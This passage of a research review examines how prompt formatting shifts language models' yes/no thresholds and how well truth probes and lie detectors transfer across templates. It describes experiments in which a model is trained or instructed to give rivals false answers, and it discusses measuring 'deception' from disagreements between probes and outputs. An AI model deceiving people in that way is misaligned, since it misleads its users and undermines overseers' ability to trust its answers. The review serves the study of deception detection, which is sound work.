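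Correcting each template's threshold is a better test, because it compares accuracy before and after the correction. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the correction reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across templates from 10.7 to 2.2 points, so the offset accounted for about 96% of the variance. This is the study's best evidence that changing the format mainly moves the threshold, at least for this model and task.

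Some prompts can still make the ranking much worse. Qwen3-0.6B's margin AUC was 0.887 under the usual prompt but only 0.60 under a prompt designed for models without chat training. No threshold would make its answers under the latter prompt much better than chance.

Arbitrary labels caused a more severe failure. When the instruction was to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, the margins of larger models could rank invalid conclusions above valid ones. With one option order, the 4-billion-parameter model did this for almost every pair of valid and invalid conclusions, giving an AUC of 0.03. Its margins contained as much information about validity as margins with an AUC of 0.97, but the model attached that information to the wrong letters.

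Subtracting a constant can't repair this, because it doesn't change the order of the items. A fitted threshold does best by putting every item on one side, which gives 50% accuracy, about what Villuri and colleagues found. A correction that only balances the two answers would do worse, leaving about 9% of the answers right under the bell-curve assumption. Reversing the letters would solve the problem, but a researcher needs some labelled examples to know that they are reversed.

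Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, offer a possible explanation for why letters are fragile. They probed two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. They could decode the position of the winning option from the hidden states in the middle layers as soon as the model had processed the last option, but they could decode the letter to output only in later layers, near the end of the prompt. When they shuffled the letters but left the options in place, probes for the position still worked at the earlier point, while probes for the letter failed there. Matching an option to its letter seems to be a separate step, which could go wrong even after the model has picked the right option. Wong and colleagues did not study the reversed margins, so this remains a hypothesis.

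### Repairing the threshold

If a single offset causes the errors, adjusting one number should correct them. Villuri and colleagues fitted one cut-off and, as with their probes, tested it only on logical structures left out of the fitting. Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Placing the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well. This makes both answers equally common, as in the correction by Burns and colleagues, and requires no labelled answers.

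The median works because half the conclusions are valid. If 90% were valid, at least 40% of the answers would be wrong. This correction requires knowing roughly what share of the items are true, which is easy with a benchmark but often impossible elsewhere.

| Method | Accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|
| Ordinary query | 50.0% |
| Contextual calibration | 55.9% |
| One fitted cut-off | 81.0% |
| Four worked examples | 81.4% |
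| Probe | 89.8% |
| Up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning | 90.2% |

Contextual calibration did badly because the offset depends on whether the input contains real premises and conclusions. Estimates of the offset varied by two standard deviations across different empty inputs. In the bell-curve model, an accuracy of 55.9% means the cut-off is still about 1.5 standard deviations from the right place.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, had already identified one reason empty inputs can mislead on such tasks. When the model has to judge whether one text supports another, putting "N/A" in both places creates two identical texts, and the model tends to say that the first supports the second, so the estimate of its bias includes a reaction to the repetition. Zhou and colleagues instead subtract the average score over a batch of real questions, which is close to what the median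 does here.

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found that how well contextual calibration works depends on the question type. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points on four sets of yes-or-no questions but lowered it by 10 to 14 points on exam questions with four options. A correction based on the average scores of 100 real questions avoided those losses and raised accuracy on one yes-or-no set from 59% to 88%.

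A cut-off fitted to one wording also works less well on another. Villuri and colleagues applied cut-offs from one phrasing to another, and accuracy was 77% to 83% when the two phrasings had similar offsets. When the offsets differed by two standard deviations, accuracy was 63% to 75%. This is higher than the 52% in the bell-curve table, so the table is only a rough guide here, but the correction still lost much of its value. The cut-off works across logical structures because they share a template, but a new phrasing needs a new estimate.

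Bhatt and Ivanova's results on 12 open models are even less favourable. They applied corrections fitted under one prompt format to another format. The correction kept at least 80% of both its accuracy gain and its bias reduction in only 65 of 624 cases (10%). This criterion is strict, but the average change in accuracy across all cases was also about zero.

### Worked examples and reasoning

For Qwen3-0.6B, adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as using the fitted cut-off. The offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly moved the threshold. The examples also reordered some items, since the rank correlation between the items' margins with and without them was 0.79.

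Worked examples don't always have this effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer to each of four positions in about 14,000 exam questions. With no examples in the prompt, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B differed by 15.3 points between the best and worst positions. With five examples, the difference grew to 56.9 points. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that examples bring their own biases. Examples may move the threshold towards the centre or away from it.

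When Qwen3-0.6B could write up to 2,048 tokens before answering, it was right 90.2% of the time, about the same as the probe. The best cut-off on its immediate margin gave 81%, so reasoning did more than move the threshold. The extra text probably let the model work out answers it had not reached when it read the question.

The 8-billion-parameter version had another problem. It gave 113 free-text replies without YES or NO (see the first section), which made it less accurate overall than the version half its size (93.2%). On its other replies, its accuracy was 93.7%. Villuri and colleagues present a fitted cut-off as a repair that raised accuracy from 84.8% to 94.2%, but forcing the model to choose between the two words worked just as well without any correction. The whole gain therefore came from reading the margin instead of the text.

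### An independent test

Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, found a similar pattern with three possible labels: true, false and unknown. On one set of logic problems, Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 items, so its accuracy was 33.3%. Yan and colleagues added separate constants to the scores of "true" and "false" to make the three answers about equally common, which raised accuracy to 60.2%. Constants estimated from only 25 unlabelled examples still raised it to 58.0% on average.

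Balancing the answers can't produce this gain by itself, because accuracy would have stayed near a third if the corrected answers had been unrelated to the questions. But the correction closed only about half of the gap to the probe's accuracy of 83.0%. For Qwen3-0.6B, Villuri and colleagues' cut-off closed 78% of the corresponding gap. Yan and colleagues say their results "definitively show" that the logic behind many apparent reasoning failures is intact, but an accuracy of 60% falls far short of that.

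Part of the collapse also came from Yan and colleagues scoring each label together with the closing tag that follows it. When they compared only the labels' first tokens, Qwen3.5-9B was right 56.8% of the time without any correction. On a second set of logic problems, the constants raised accuracy by 14 points for Llama-3.1-8B but produced no reliable gain for two Pythia models.

### Where the offset explains less

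The larger Qwen3 models had little offset to correct, but the probe still did slightly better than the margin. The probe's AUC was 0.989 in both the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models, while the margin's was 0.979 and 0.980. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 items wrongly, and the probe was right on 52 of them (63.4%). Villuri and colleagues treat this as evidence of remaining concealment. However, the probe was right on 95.0% of all the items, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 that the model answered correctly.

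Part of the probe's success doesn't depend on checking the logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, so that the hidden states reflected only the candidate sentence, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. A negated sentence can look implausible regardless of the premises, and 527 of the 600 invalid conclusions in the main set had their polarity reversed. For conclusions that swapped the roles of two things while keeping the same words, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The hidden states therefore reflect the premises, but the overall AUC exaggerates how much. The margin may also benefit from the implausibility of negated sentences.

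A second task removed this clue. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the candidate sentence gives its final position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the sentence alone didn't show whether it was true. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581. Villuri and colleagues classify this result as absence.

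On shorter paths, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The margin's gain over chance (0.5) was 43% of the probe's, compared with 83% on the logic task. A better threshold would have helped little here. Whether most hidden knowledge is already in the output scores therefore depends on the task, and the claim looks weakest where the model can only partly solve the problem.

Comparisons with probes are harder to interpret when models write a conclusion instead of judging one. Villuri and colleagues used ten visible features, such as length and completeness, to predict whether such conclusions were right. For the 4-billion-parameter model, these features gave an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. Many wrong answers were fragments or half-finished sentences, so a probe could score well by detecting those. Models may still have hidden knowledge when they write answers,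 but a probe's AUC can't establish this unless it exceeds the AUC achievable from the visible text alone.

All these tasks are synthetic and in English, and the models have at most 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues also did not intervene on the hidden states to move the threshold, so their evidence for the mechanism is correlational. Dong and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence by adding a fixed direction to the hidden states of five models that had to decide whether to use a software tool. This raised Mistral-24B's tool use from 37% to 55% of cases. They also trained four models to imitate their altered versions, which moved the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity.

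The offset does not appear to come from training models to please users. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which had no such training, already had an offset of 2.6 and answered YES almost every time. The 4-billion-parameter base model had an offset of −0.2. However, the base and later-trained versions of the small model were tested with different prompts, so their offsets are not strictly comparable.

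### Larger and newer models

The direction of the bias varies between models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that yes-or-no wordings mostly led to fewer positive answers than a neutral wording. Bhatt and Ivanova found a moderate preference for "No", whereas Qwen3-0.6B favoured YES. Dong and colleagues found that two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria on opposite sides of zero, meaning they were biased in opposite directions.

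Asking the reverse question can show whether a model is biased towards a word or needs more evidence before it acts. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise and then whether it was a mistake. A model that answers "No" to both may be biased towards that word. Word bias explained most of the apparent caution in four of the 16 models they tested this way. The other 12 remained cautious after a correction for this bias.

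Bias also persists in models much larger than Qwen3-0.6B. *Beyond Performance* (2024) found it across 279 tasks in models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, even after attempts to correct it. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models whether conclusions follow from statements with words such as "probably" and "might". They scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose right answer was Yes or on those whose right answer was No, whichever was lower, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Only nine models did better than chance.

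In experiments by Li and colleagues, the position of the right answer mattered less for the largest models. When models answered directly, without examples, the gap between the best and worst positions was 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the gap was 12.1 points for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and 6.6 for one with 8 billion. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced DeepSeek-V4's gap to 1.5 points, and models with built-in reasoning showed almost no position bias. But with built-in reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese questions, even when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

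Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found large biases in ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Huang asked the models whether they approved of an action in a moral dilemma, and separately whether they opposed it. Huang also varied the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, to separate preferences for a word, for a position, and for the affirmative verdict whatever its label. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91, made up of −0.70 for the word "no" and −0.21 for the option listed last.

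With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased when Huang compared only the yes-or-no questions (−0.08). With neutral labels, it preferred the affirmative verdict by 0.42. Swapping the answer words or their order would not have revealed this preference.

Moral dilemmas are likely to bring out such biases, because a model with no clear preference between two actions can easily be swayed towards either. The effect on factual questions could be much smaller. The models' underlying views were fairly stable, however. When the models stated their decisions in free text and another model classified them, the classified decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with separate numerical ratings. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from the yes-or-no format.

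## Why truth probes also depend on the format

A template that favours one answer word can make a model answer many questions wrongly. A probe doesn't choose between answer words, but it reads hidden states, which also change with the template and can differ greatly between templates in the last layers. Weights that separate true statements from false ones under one template may therefore fail under another.

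Researchers have two ways to test how a new template affects a truth probe. They can retrain the probe on hidden states collected under the new template, to see whether truth can still be read from them. They can also apply the old probe to those hidden states with its weights frozen, to see whether its direction and threshold still fit. A frozen probe can fail completely even when a retrained one is perfectly accurate.

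### What a new template can do to a probe

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. Under the old template, true statements have hidden states near (1, 0) and false ones near (−1, 0). The probe classifies a statement as true if the first number is positive. The table shows four invented templates, each with equal numbers of true and false statements.

| Effect of the new template | True statements near | False statements near | Frozen probe, AUC | Frozen probe, accuracy | Retrained probe, AUC |
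|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states shift | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| The truth direction turns | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| The truth direction reverses | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| The two classes merge | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |

In the first row, the template adds (3, 0) to every state. This raises all the probe's scores by the same amount, which acts as a threshold offset, so the probe classifies every statement as true.

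A new prompt format can change the direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. If the new direction is perpendicular to the old one, a probe trained on the old format performs at chance, and if it is reversed, the probe's labels are reversed too. A probe trained on the new format would still work in both cases, and would fail only if the activations for true and false statements merged. The old probe's AUC is 0.5 whether the activations have merged or the direction has become perpendicular, so it can't be used to distinguish the two.

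### Retrained probes on unfamiliar text

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tests truth probes on ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers altered true and false statements from four datasets, then trained and tested new probes on each altered set. The alterations were typos, stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, clauses reordered in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negation, and translation into French and Spanish. The researchers tested a linear probe, a small neural network, and P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether a statement is correct.

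To put the changes on one scale, they used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model:

PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*uᵢ* | earlier tokens)),

where *N* is the number of tokens and *uᵢ* is the token at position *i*. If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, the perplexity is 4.5. If a typo lowers one of the 0.5s to 0.005, it rises to 14.1. In a model with public training data, altered sets with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in that data (correlation −0.69). Perplexity is therefore a reasonable, if rough, measure of unfamiliarity.

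The researchers then fitted a line to AUC against average perplexity. A steeper downward slope means that a method's AUC falls more as the text becomes less familiar. For Llama-3.1-8B on simple factual statements, all three methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96. The slopes were −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for P(True). (The paper's tables swap the two probe figures, but the difference is smaller than their standard errors.) So even retrained probes did worse on less familiar text, although their AUC fell less than that of P(True).

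In the largest model, the order was reversed. The table compares the slopes of the non-linear probe and P(True) in two Llama-3.1 models.

| Dataset | 8B, probe | 8B, P(True) | 70B, probe | 70B, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-False (simple statements) | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | −0.77 | −0.78 | −1.77 | −0.73 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −0.46 | −1.25 | −2.22 | −1.36 |
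| MMLU (exam questions) | −1.76 | −1.95 | −5.30 | −0.92 |

As models got larger, P(True) became somewhat more robust on three of the four datasets, while the probe became much less robust on all four. So the same typos could hurt P(True) more than the probe in one model, and the probe more than P(True) in another.

The comparison between the two models is less reliable than the one within the 70B model. The study calls its slopes standardised, but if both variables were standardised, a slope would equal the correlation and could not go below −1. If perplexity kept its original scale, the larger model may have had a narrower range of perplexities, and the same drop in AUC would then give a steeper slope. A narrower range can't explain why the probe did worse than P(True) within the 70B model, since both slopes use the same perplexities.

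The choice of layer may explain some of this dependence on format. The researchers tried six layers and kept the one that worked best on the original statements. In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, they tried none between layer 28 and the eighth from the end. Another layer might have worked better on the altered statements.

A probe's slope can also be flat because the probe performed poorly from the start. The smallest Llama had an AUC of 0.59 on the original statements, so it could fall only slightly before reaching chance, and the researchers left it out of their comparison by size. For the linear probe on Gemma-3-4B, they report slopes of 0.00 with standard errors of 0.00 on all four datasets, which is what a probe at chance throughout would produce.

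Two changes did not fit the general pattern. Translation lowered the AUC sharply without raising perplexity. Negation left the probes' AUC unchanged but lowered P(True)'s. The researchers take the stable AUC to mean that the model's representation of truth is robust to negation. However, every statement in the negated set contained a negation, so a new probe could detect whether the original claim was true and reverse the result. The P(True) query gave the right answer only if the model took account of the word "not".

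In these experiments, truth became harder to read from the last token at one layer. This does not establish the title's claim that knowledge itself is brittle, because the information could remain at other tokens or layers. Unlike a change of separator or answer label, a typo in a name can also make it unclear which person or city a statement is about.

### From a bare statement to a question

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) kept the statements the same and changed the text around them. One template was the statement alone, such as "The city of Paris is in France." The other added "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on facts about cities, counting tasks and arithmetic.

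Retrained probes worked under both templates, although for some tasks they succeeded at a later layer or had a lower best AUC when the question was included. But for simple, negated and paired facts, the probes trained on the two templates had nearly orthogonal weight vectors. The wording of the question mattered much less, and probes trained with "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?" pointed in much the same direction as those trained with "Is the following correct?"

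Orthogonal weights don't prove that a frozen probe will fail. For example, if the average true and false states differ by (1, 1), probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) can both separate them, although the cosine between the probes is zero. The training sets for simple facts had 1,116 statements, while each hidden state had 4,096 numbers, so many different weight vectors could have fitted the data. But chance in training probably doesn't explain the whole result, because probes trained under different questions agreed closely.

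More direct evidence comes from probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on bare statements and then tested, without retraining, on the same kind of statement inside the question template. For simple and negated facts, AUC dropped sharply at some layers but not at others. For the counting tasks, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", the drop was large at every layer. Arithmetic probes transferred better, and their largest drop came at a layer where AUC was only about 0.65 even on bare statements. A researcher who tested a single layer could therefore have concluded either that the probe transfers or that it doesn't, depending on the layer.

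The two templates also end in different tokens, a full stop and a colon. To test whether this caused the difference, Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon in "Answer:" with a full stop, but the probe directions hardly changed. When they removed the word "Answer" and kept the question at the start, the directions became closely aligned with those for bare statements, so the question alone was not enough to cause the difference.

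This may be because adding the word "Answer" means the probe reads the hidden state just before the model responds. That state may contain the coming answer as well as information about the statement. Putting the nonsense prefix "Green table running bright." before the statement and "Answer:" after it also turned the probe's direction away from the one for bare statements, though less than the question did. Some of the effect therefore comes from the extra tokens or the answer cue, regardless of the instruction.

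### Where the probe reads

The distance between a statement and the probed token also affects how well truth probes work. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, put about 5,200 true and false statements into conversations and tested two models with 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on bare statements transferred well to short conversations that ended with the assistant's true or false statement, but poorly when the conversation continued with unrelated small talk. Training the probes on one of the short conversations instead did not fix this.

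Truth probes trained on short conversations worked considerably better on long ones when every conversation ended with the same request to consider whether it contained truths or lies. A control request to count letters helped less but still worked better than no request, so part of the benefit came from giving all the prompts the same ending and part from asking about truth. However, the request about truth slightly reduced accuracy in some transfers between short formats.

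Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average hidden state for each format and topic before they trained and tested their probes. This removes any constant shift, so their accuracies measure how well the direction works, not the threshold. Someone checking a single new conversation can't compute this average and would need another way to estimate the threshold for that format.

A truth probe may work best when it reads a token that is not part of the statement. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models 1,486 factual questions. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the relevant facts, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on the last token of plain statements separated true answers from false ones with an AUC of 0.628. Reading the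 marker that ends a turn instead raised the AUC to 0.900. Also putting the training statements into the model's chat template made almost no further difference on this test (0.899).

The improvement didn't carry over to every model. With both the end-of-turn marker and the chat template, the probe's AUC fell from 0.840 to 0.735 in Gemma 3 27B but rose from 0.625 to 0.672 in Gemma 4 31B. The Gemma comparisons change the token and the template together, so their separate effects are unknown.

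Token positions counted backwards from the end of the prompt may not be comparable across models. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, points out that the text that opens the assistant's turn is several tokens long in Llama and shorter in Gemma. The third token from the end is therefore a different kind of token in each model, so a difference between their probes may partly reflect their chat templates.

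### Added context and paraphrases

Adding a premise before a statement can also change the score a probe gives the statement, according to Poulis and colleagues' summary of *Truth-Value Judgment in Language Models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025). This change isn't necessarily a fault. After a premise that Sting has left music and joined the police, a probe should perhaps give "Sting is a police officer" a higher score. A new separator is different because it adds no information that would justify a change in score.

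Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far context turns the direction itself. For each statement, they subtracted the hidden state before a false completion from the one before a true completion. They did this with and without a relevant passage in the prompt and calculated the angle between the two resulting vectors:

θ = arccos(*v*₁·*v*₂ / (‖*v*₁‖ ‖*v*₂‖)).

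In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the vectors were nearly orthogonal in the early layers, and the angle between them shrank in the middle layers. In the later layers, the angle stayed about the same or grew again, depending on the model and dataset. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training rotated the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

Adarsh and colleagues suggest that the models keep distinct representations for statements with and without context, because the angle never fell to zero. But they averaged the angles for individual statements, and any variation specific to a prompt makes a statement's angle positive, so an average of zero was never likely. The differences between layers and between types of context are better evidence.

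*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a larger failure. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones, and trained a probe to tell the versions' hidden states apart. The probe's AUC was at least 0.9997 in every model, but it fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when Zolfaghari paraphrased 106 questions without retraining the probe. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction the probe found depends heavily on the wording of the questions.

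Other results in the same study make that conclusion doubtful. The frozen probe also transferred from TruthfulQA to MMLU, which has entirely different questions, with an AUC above 0.99 in four of the five models. A probe that works on new questions should also work on reworded versions of the old ones. The amount of rewording also made little difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.587 with synonyms, 0.593 with a new sentence structure and 0.579 after translation into another language and back.

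The models, rather than the paraphrases, may have caused the probe's fall to near chance. Zolfaghari notes that the fine-tuned versions in the paraphrase test may have had different training settings from those in the main experiment, because the original computing environment was lost. The probe may also have learned to recognise traces of fine-tuning. In a control experiment, a similar probe distinguished two versions trained on data unrelated to honesty with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. The fall is therefore weak evidence about how paraphrasing affects a probe that separates true from false statements within one model.

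### When a probe learns the prescribed answer

Even a probe with perfect accuracy on its training format may have learned something other than truth. Jayabahu shows this with a game where the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the correct bit and a rival the opposite.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
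| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, the labels for "truth" and "prescribed answer" are identical. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The data can't show which one the probe has learned, and more conversations with allies would not help. In conversations with rivals, the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUC for the truth and its AUC for the prescribed answer add up to 1.

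In one experiment, Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model then gave rivals the wrong bit every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had erased or disguised the truth.

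That comparison is not entirely fair, since the second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals. The prompt also contains the bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore tested a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. This makes copying a less likely explanation, though it doesn't show that the model used the information.

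Aliasing also complicates the distinction between frozen and retrained probes. Without changing Llama-3.1-8B's weights, Jayabahu gave it system prompts that told it in different ways how to treat rivals. When Jayabahu retrained a probe on conversations with allies for each of 14 prompts, its AUC on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The AUC of a frozen probe, trained under one further prompt, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, the retrained probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the frozen probe had 0.986, although both were right about every held-out conversation with an ally.

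A low AUC for a retrained probe therefore doesn't prove that the truth has become unreadable, because the probe may have learned a different feature from the new training data. A frozen probe can also mislead. Jayabahu trained one on prompts that contained the bit and applied it where the model had to infer the bit. Its AUC fell to as low as 0.282 in a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, while retrained probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both kinds of probe before attributing a difference to the model's representations.

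Ordinary question sets can cause a milder form of the same problem. If a model answers 95% of the training questions correctly, the right answer and the model's answer differ on only 5% of them, so a probe could do well by learning either. The difference matters most on the questions the model gets wrong, which are the ones that interest researchers looking for hidden knowledge.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested for three other features that a probe could mistake for truth. In each test, the feature favours the false answer:

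- **Likelihood:** earlier turns reward wrong answers, so the model finds a wrong answer more probable.
- **Persona belief:** the system prompt describes a character with a false belief but leaves the model free to disagree.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

They also repeated their test with the fact-denying characters. In the original version, only false answers followed a system prompt describing such a character, so the prompt revealed which answers were false. In the repeat, both the true and the false answer followed that prompt. The table shows the AUC of successive versions of a probe in Llama 3.3 70B.

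| Probe | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of a plain statement | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| End-of-turn marker | 0.898 | 0.923 | 0.465 | 0.164 |
| End-of-turn marker and chat template | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, with added conflicting instructions | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first three probes almost always ranked a wrong answer that followed the instruction above a right answer that didn't. Adding training examples in which following an instruction meant giving a false answer fixed this, while changing the token or the template did not. For example, the instruction "always answer with No" came before a question whose right answer is yes. Von Klinski and colleagues designed these examples to separate truth from compliance and likelihood, so perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising.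 The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 with the character prompts is more informative, because the training data contained no such characters.

### Evidence that probes can transfer

Some probes keep working after substantial changes in wording. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them, without retraining, on negated ones. They counted any AUC above 0.5 (chance level) as success, which is a low bar. The probes met it on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also transferred to pairs joined by "and" or "or". Bao and colleagues also report transfer to question answering.

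Bao and colleagues attribute the improvement to more capable models having more consistent truth directions, but the choice of layer may also have contributed. They probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12. In the instruction-tuned version, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on affirmative facts got negated ones almost entirely backwards in layers 4 to 10 but worked well on them from the middle layers on. Around layer 12, a direction that reverses under negation was still about as strong as one that doesn't. A somewhat later layer might have given Bao and colleagues better results with the smaller model.

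The good transfer in the 70B model is compatible with its steep slopes in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. Bao and colleagues tested whether one direction works for both affirmative and negated statements, while the slopes show how well new probes work on increasingly garbled text. A large model could represent truth consistently across clean sentences and still be harder to probe when the text is full of typos.

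A question template can help a probe transfer to a new task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the prompt contained just the statement. With a question in the prompt, their average AUC on the facts was 0.96. Probes still transferred poorly to harder tasks, whatever the template. With only the statement in the prompt, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a retrained probe reached 0.82.

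A probe trained on several formats may work better on a new one. Jayabahu trained a probe on two of the four templates in which Gemma-2-9B had to infer the bit. On the other two, the frozen probe had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards. All four templates required the same kind of comparison, so this is evidence of transfer across wordings but doesn't test transfer across kinds of reasoning.

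Most of these transfer tests measure only how well a probe ranks statements, so a probe could pass and still classify nearly every statement as true under a new template. In Jayabahu's experiment with the system prompts, which gives some idea of the risk, the frozen probe's accuracy in conversations with allies ranged from 79% to 100%. When researchers sort disagreements by the probe's confidence, a shift in its scores can turn an uncertain verdict into a confident one without changing the ranking.

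## How formatting changes the mix of disagreements

A new template can shift a query's margins or make a frozen probe misjudge statements it used to sort correctly. Either change moves questions between the cells of the grid that Liu and colleagues used. A model can therefore look more or less "deceptive" even though its hidden states contain the same information. Liu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that later work could systematically study how prompts affect the mix of disagreements. No preprint seems to have counted their categories across many templates, so the size of the effect in real models is unknown. A constructed example shows how large it could be.

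### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. Half the items are true and half are false. The margins for *yes* over *no* follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for true items and −1 for false ones. The query counts as confident if its margin is more than 1 away from zero, which corresponds to a two-word probability above 73%, slightly stricter than the original cut-off of ⅔. Regardless of the query's result, the probe is confidently right on 80% of the items, unsure on 15% and confidently wrong on 5%.

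Suppose a new template adds the same amount to every margin and changes nothing else. If it adds 3, a false item with a margin of −0.5 moves to 2.5, so the query's answer goes from correct with low confidence to wrong with high confidence.

| Added to every margin | Threshold offset | AUC of the margin | Accuracy | Query confidently wrong | "Deception" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 84% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
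| 1 | 0.7 | 0.92 | 74% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.92 | 58% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.92 | 51% | 42.1% | 33.7% |

The last column is the previous column multiplied by 0.8, because the probe is confidently right on 80% of any group of items. Under the original template, a confident error requires a margin two standard deviations from its average, which is rare. After a shift of 3, the margins of false items are centred on +2, and 84% of them exceed 1. The model now almost never gets true items wrong. So about 42% of all items are confident errors, nearly all of them false items that the model accepts.

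A shift of this size is realistic because it gives a threshold offset of 2.1, less than half of the 4.6 that Villuri and colleagues measured in Qwen3-0.6B.

The share of items with disagreements hardly changes, from 53% before the shift of 3 to 57% after it, but "deception" grows from 3% of the disagreements to 59%. In most of the original disagreements, the probe was confident and the query unsure, which the grid counts as heterogeneity. The shift turns many of these into confident errors. A researcher who saw only the second template would conclude that the model usually has the right answer and gives the wrong one, even though subtracting 3 from every margin would undo the whole effect.

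The share of items that count as "deception" rises after the shift even if the probe and the query do not err independently. The probe is not confidently right on 20% of the items. Even if the query were confidently wrong on all of those, 22% of the items would still count as "deception" after the shift. Before the shift, the share could be at most 2.3% under any pattern of errors.

A template can also change the "deception" count without changing any answers. If it doubles every margin, accuracy and AUC stay the same, but the "deception" rate rises from 1.8% to 5.3%. If it halves every margin, the rate drops to 0.1%.

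### When the probe changes as well

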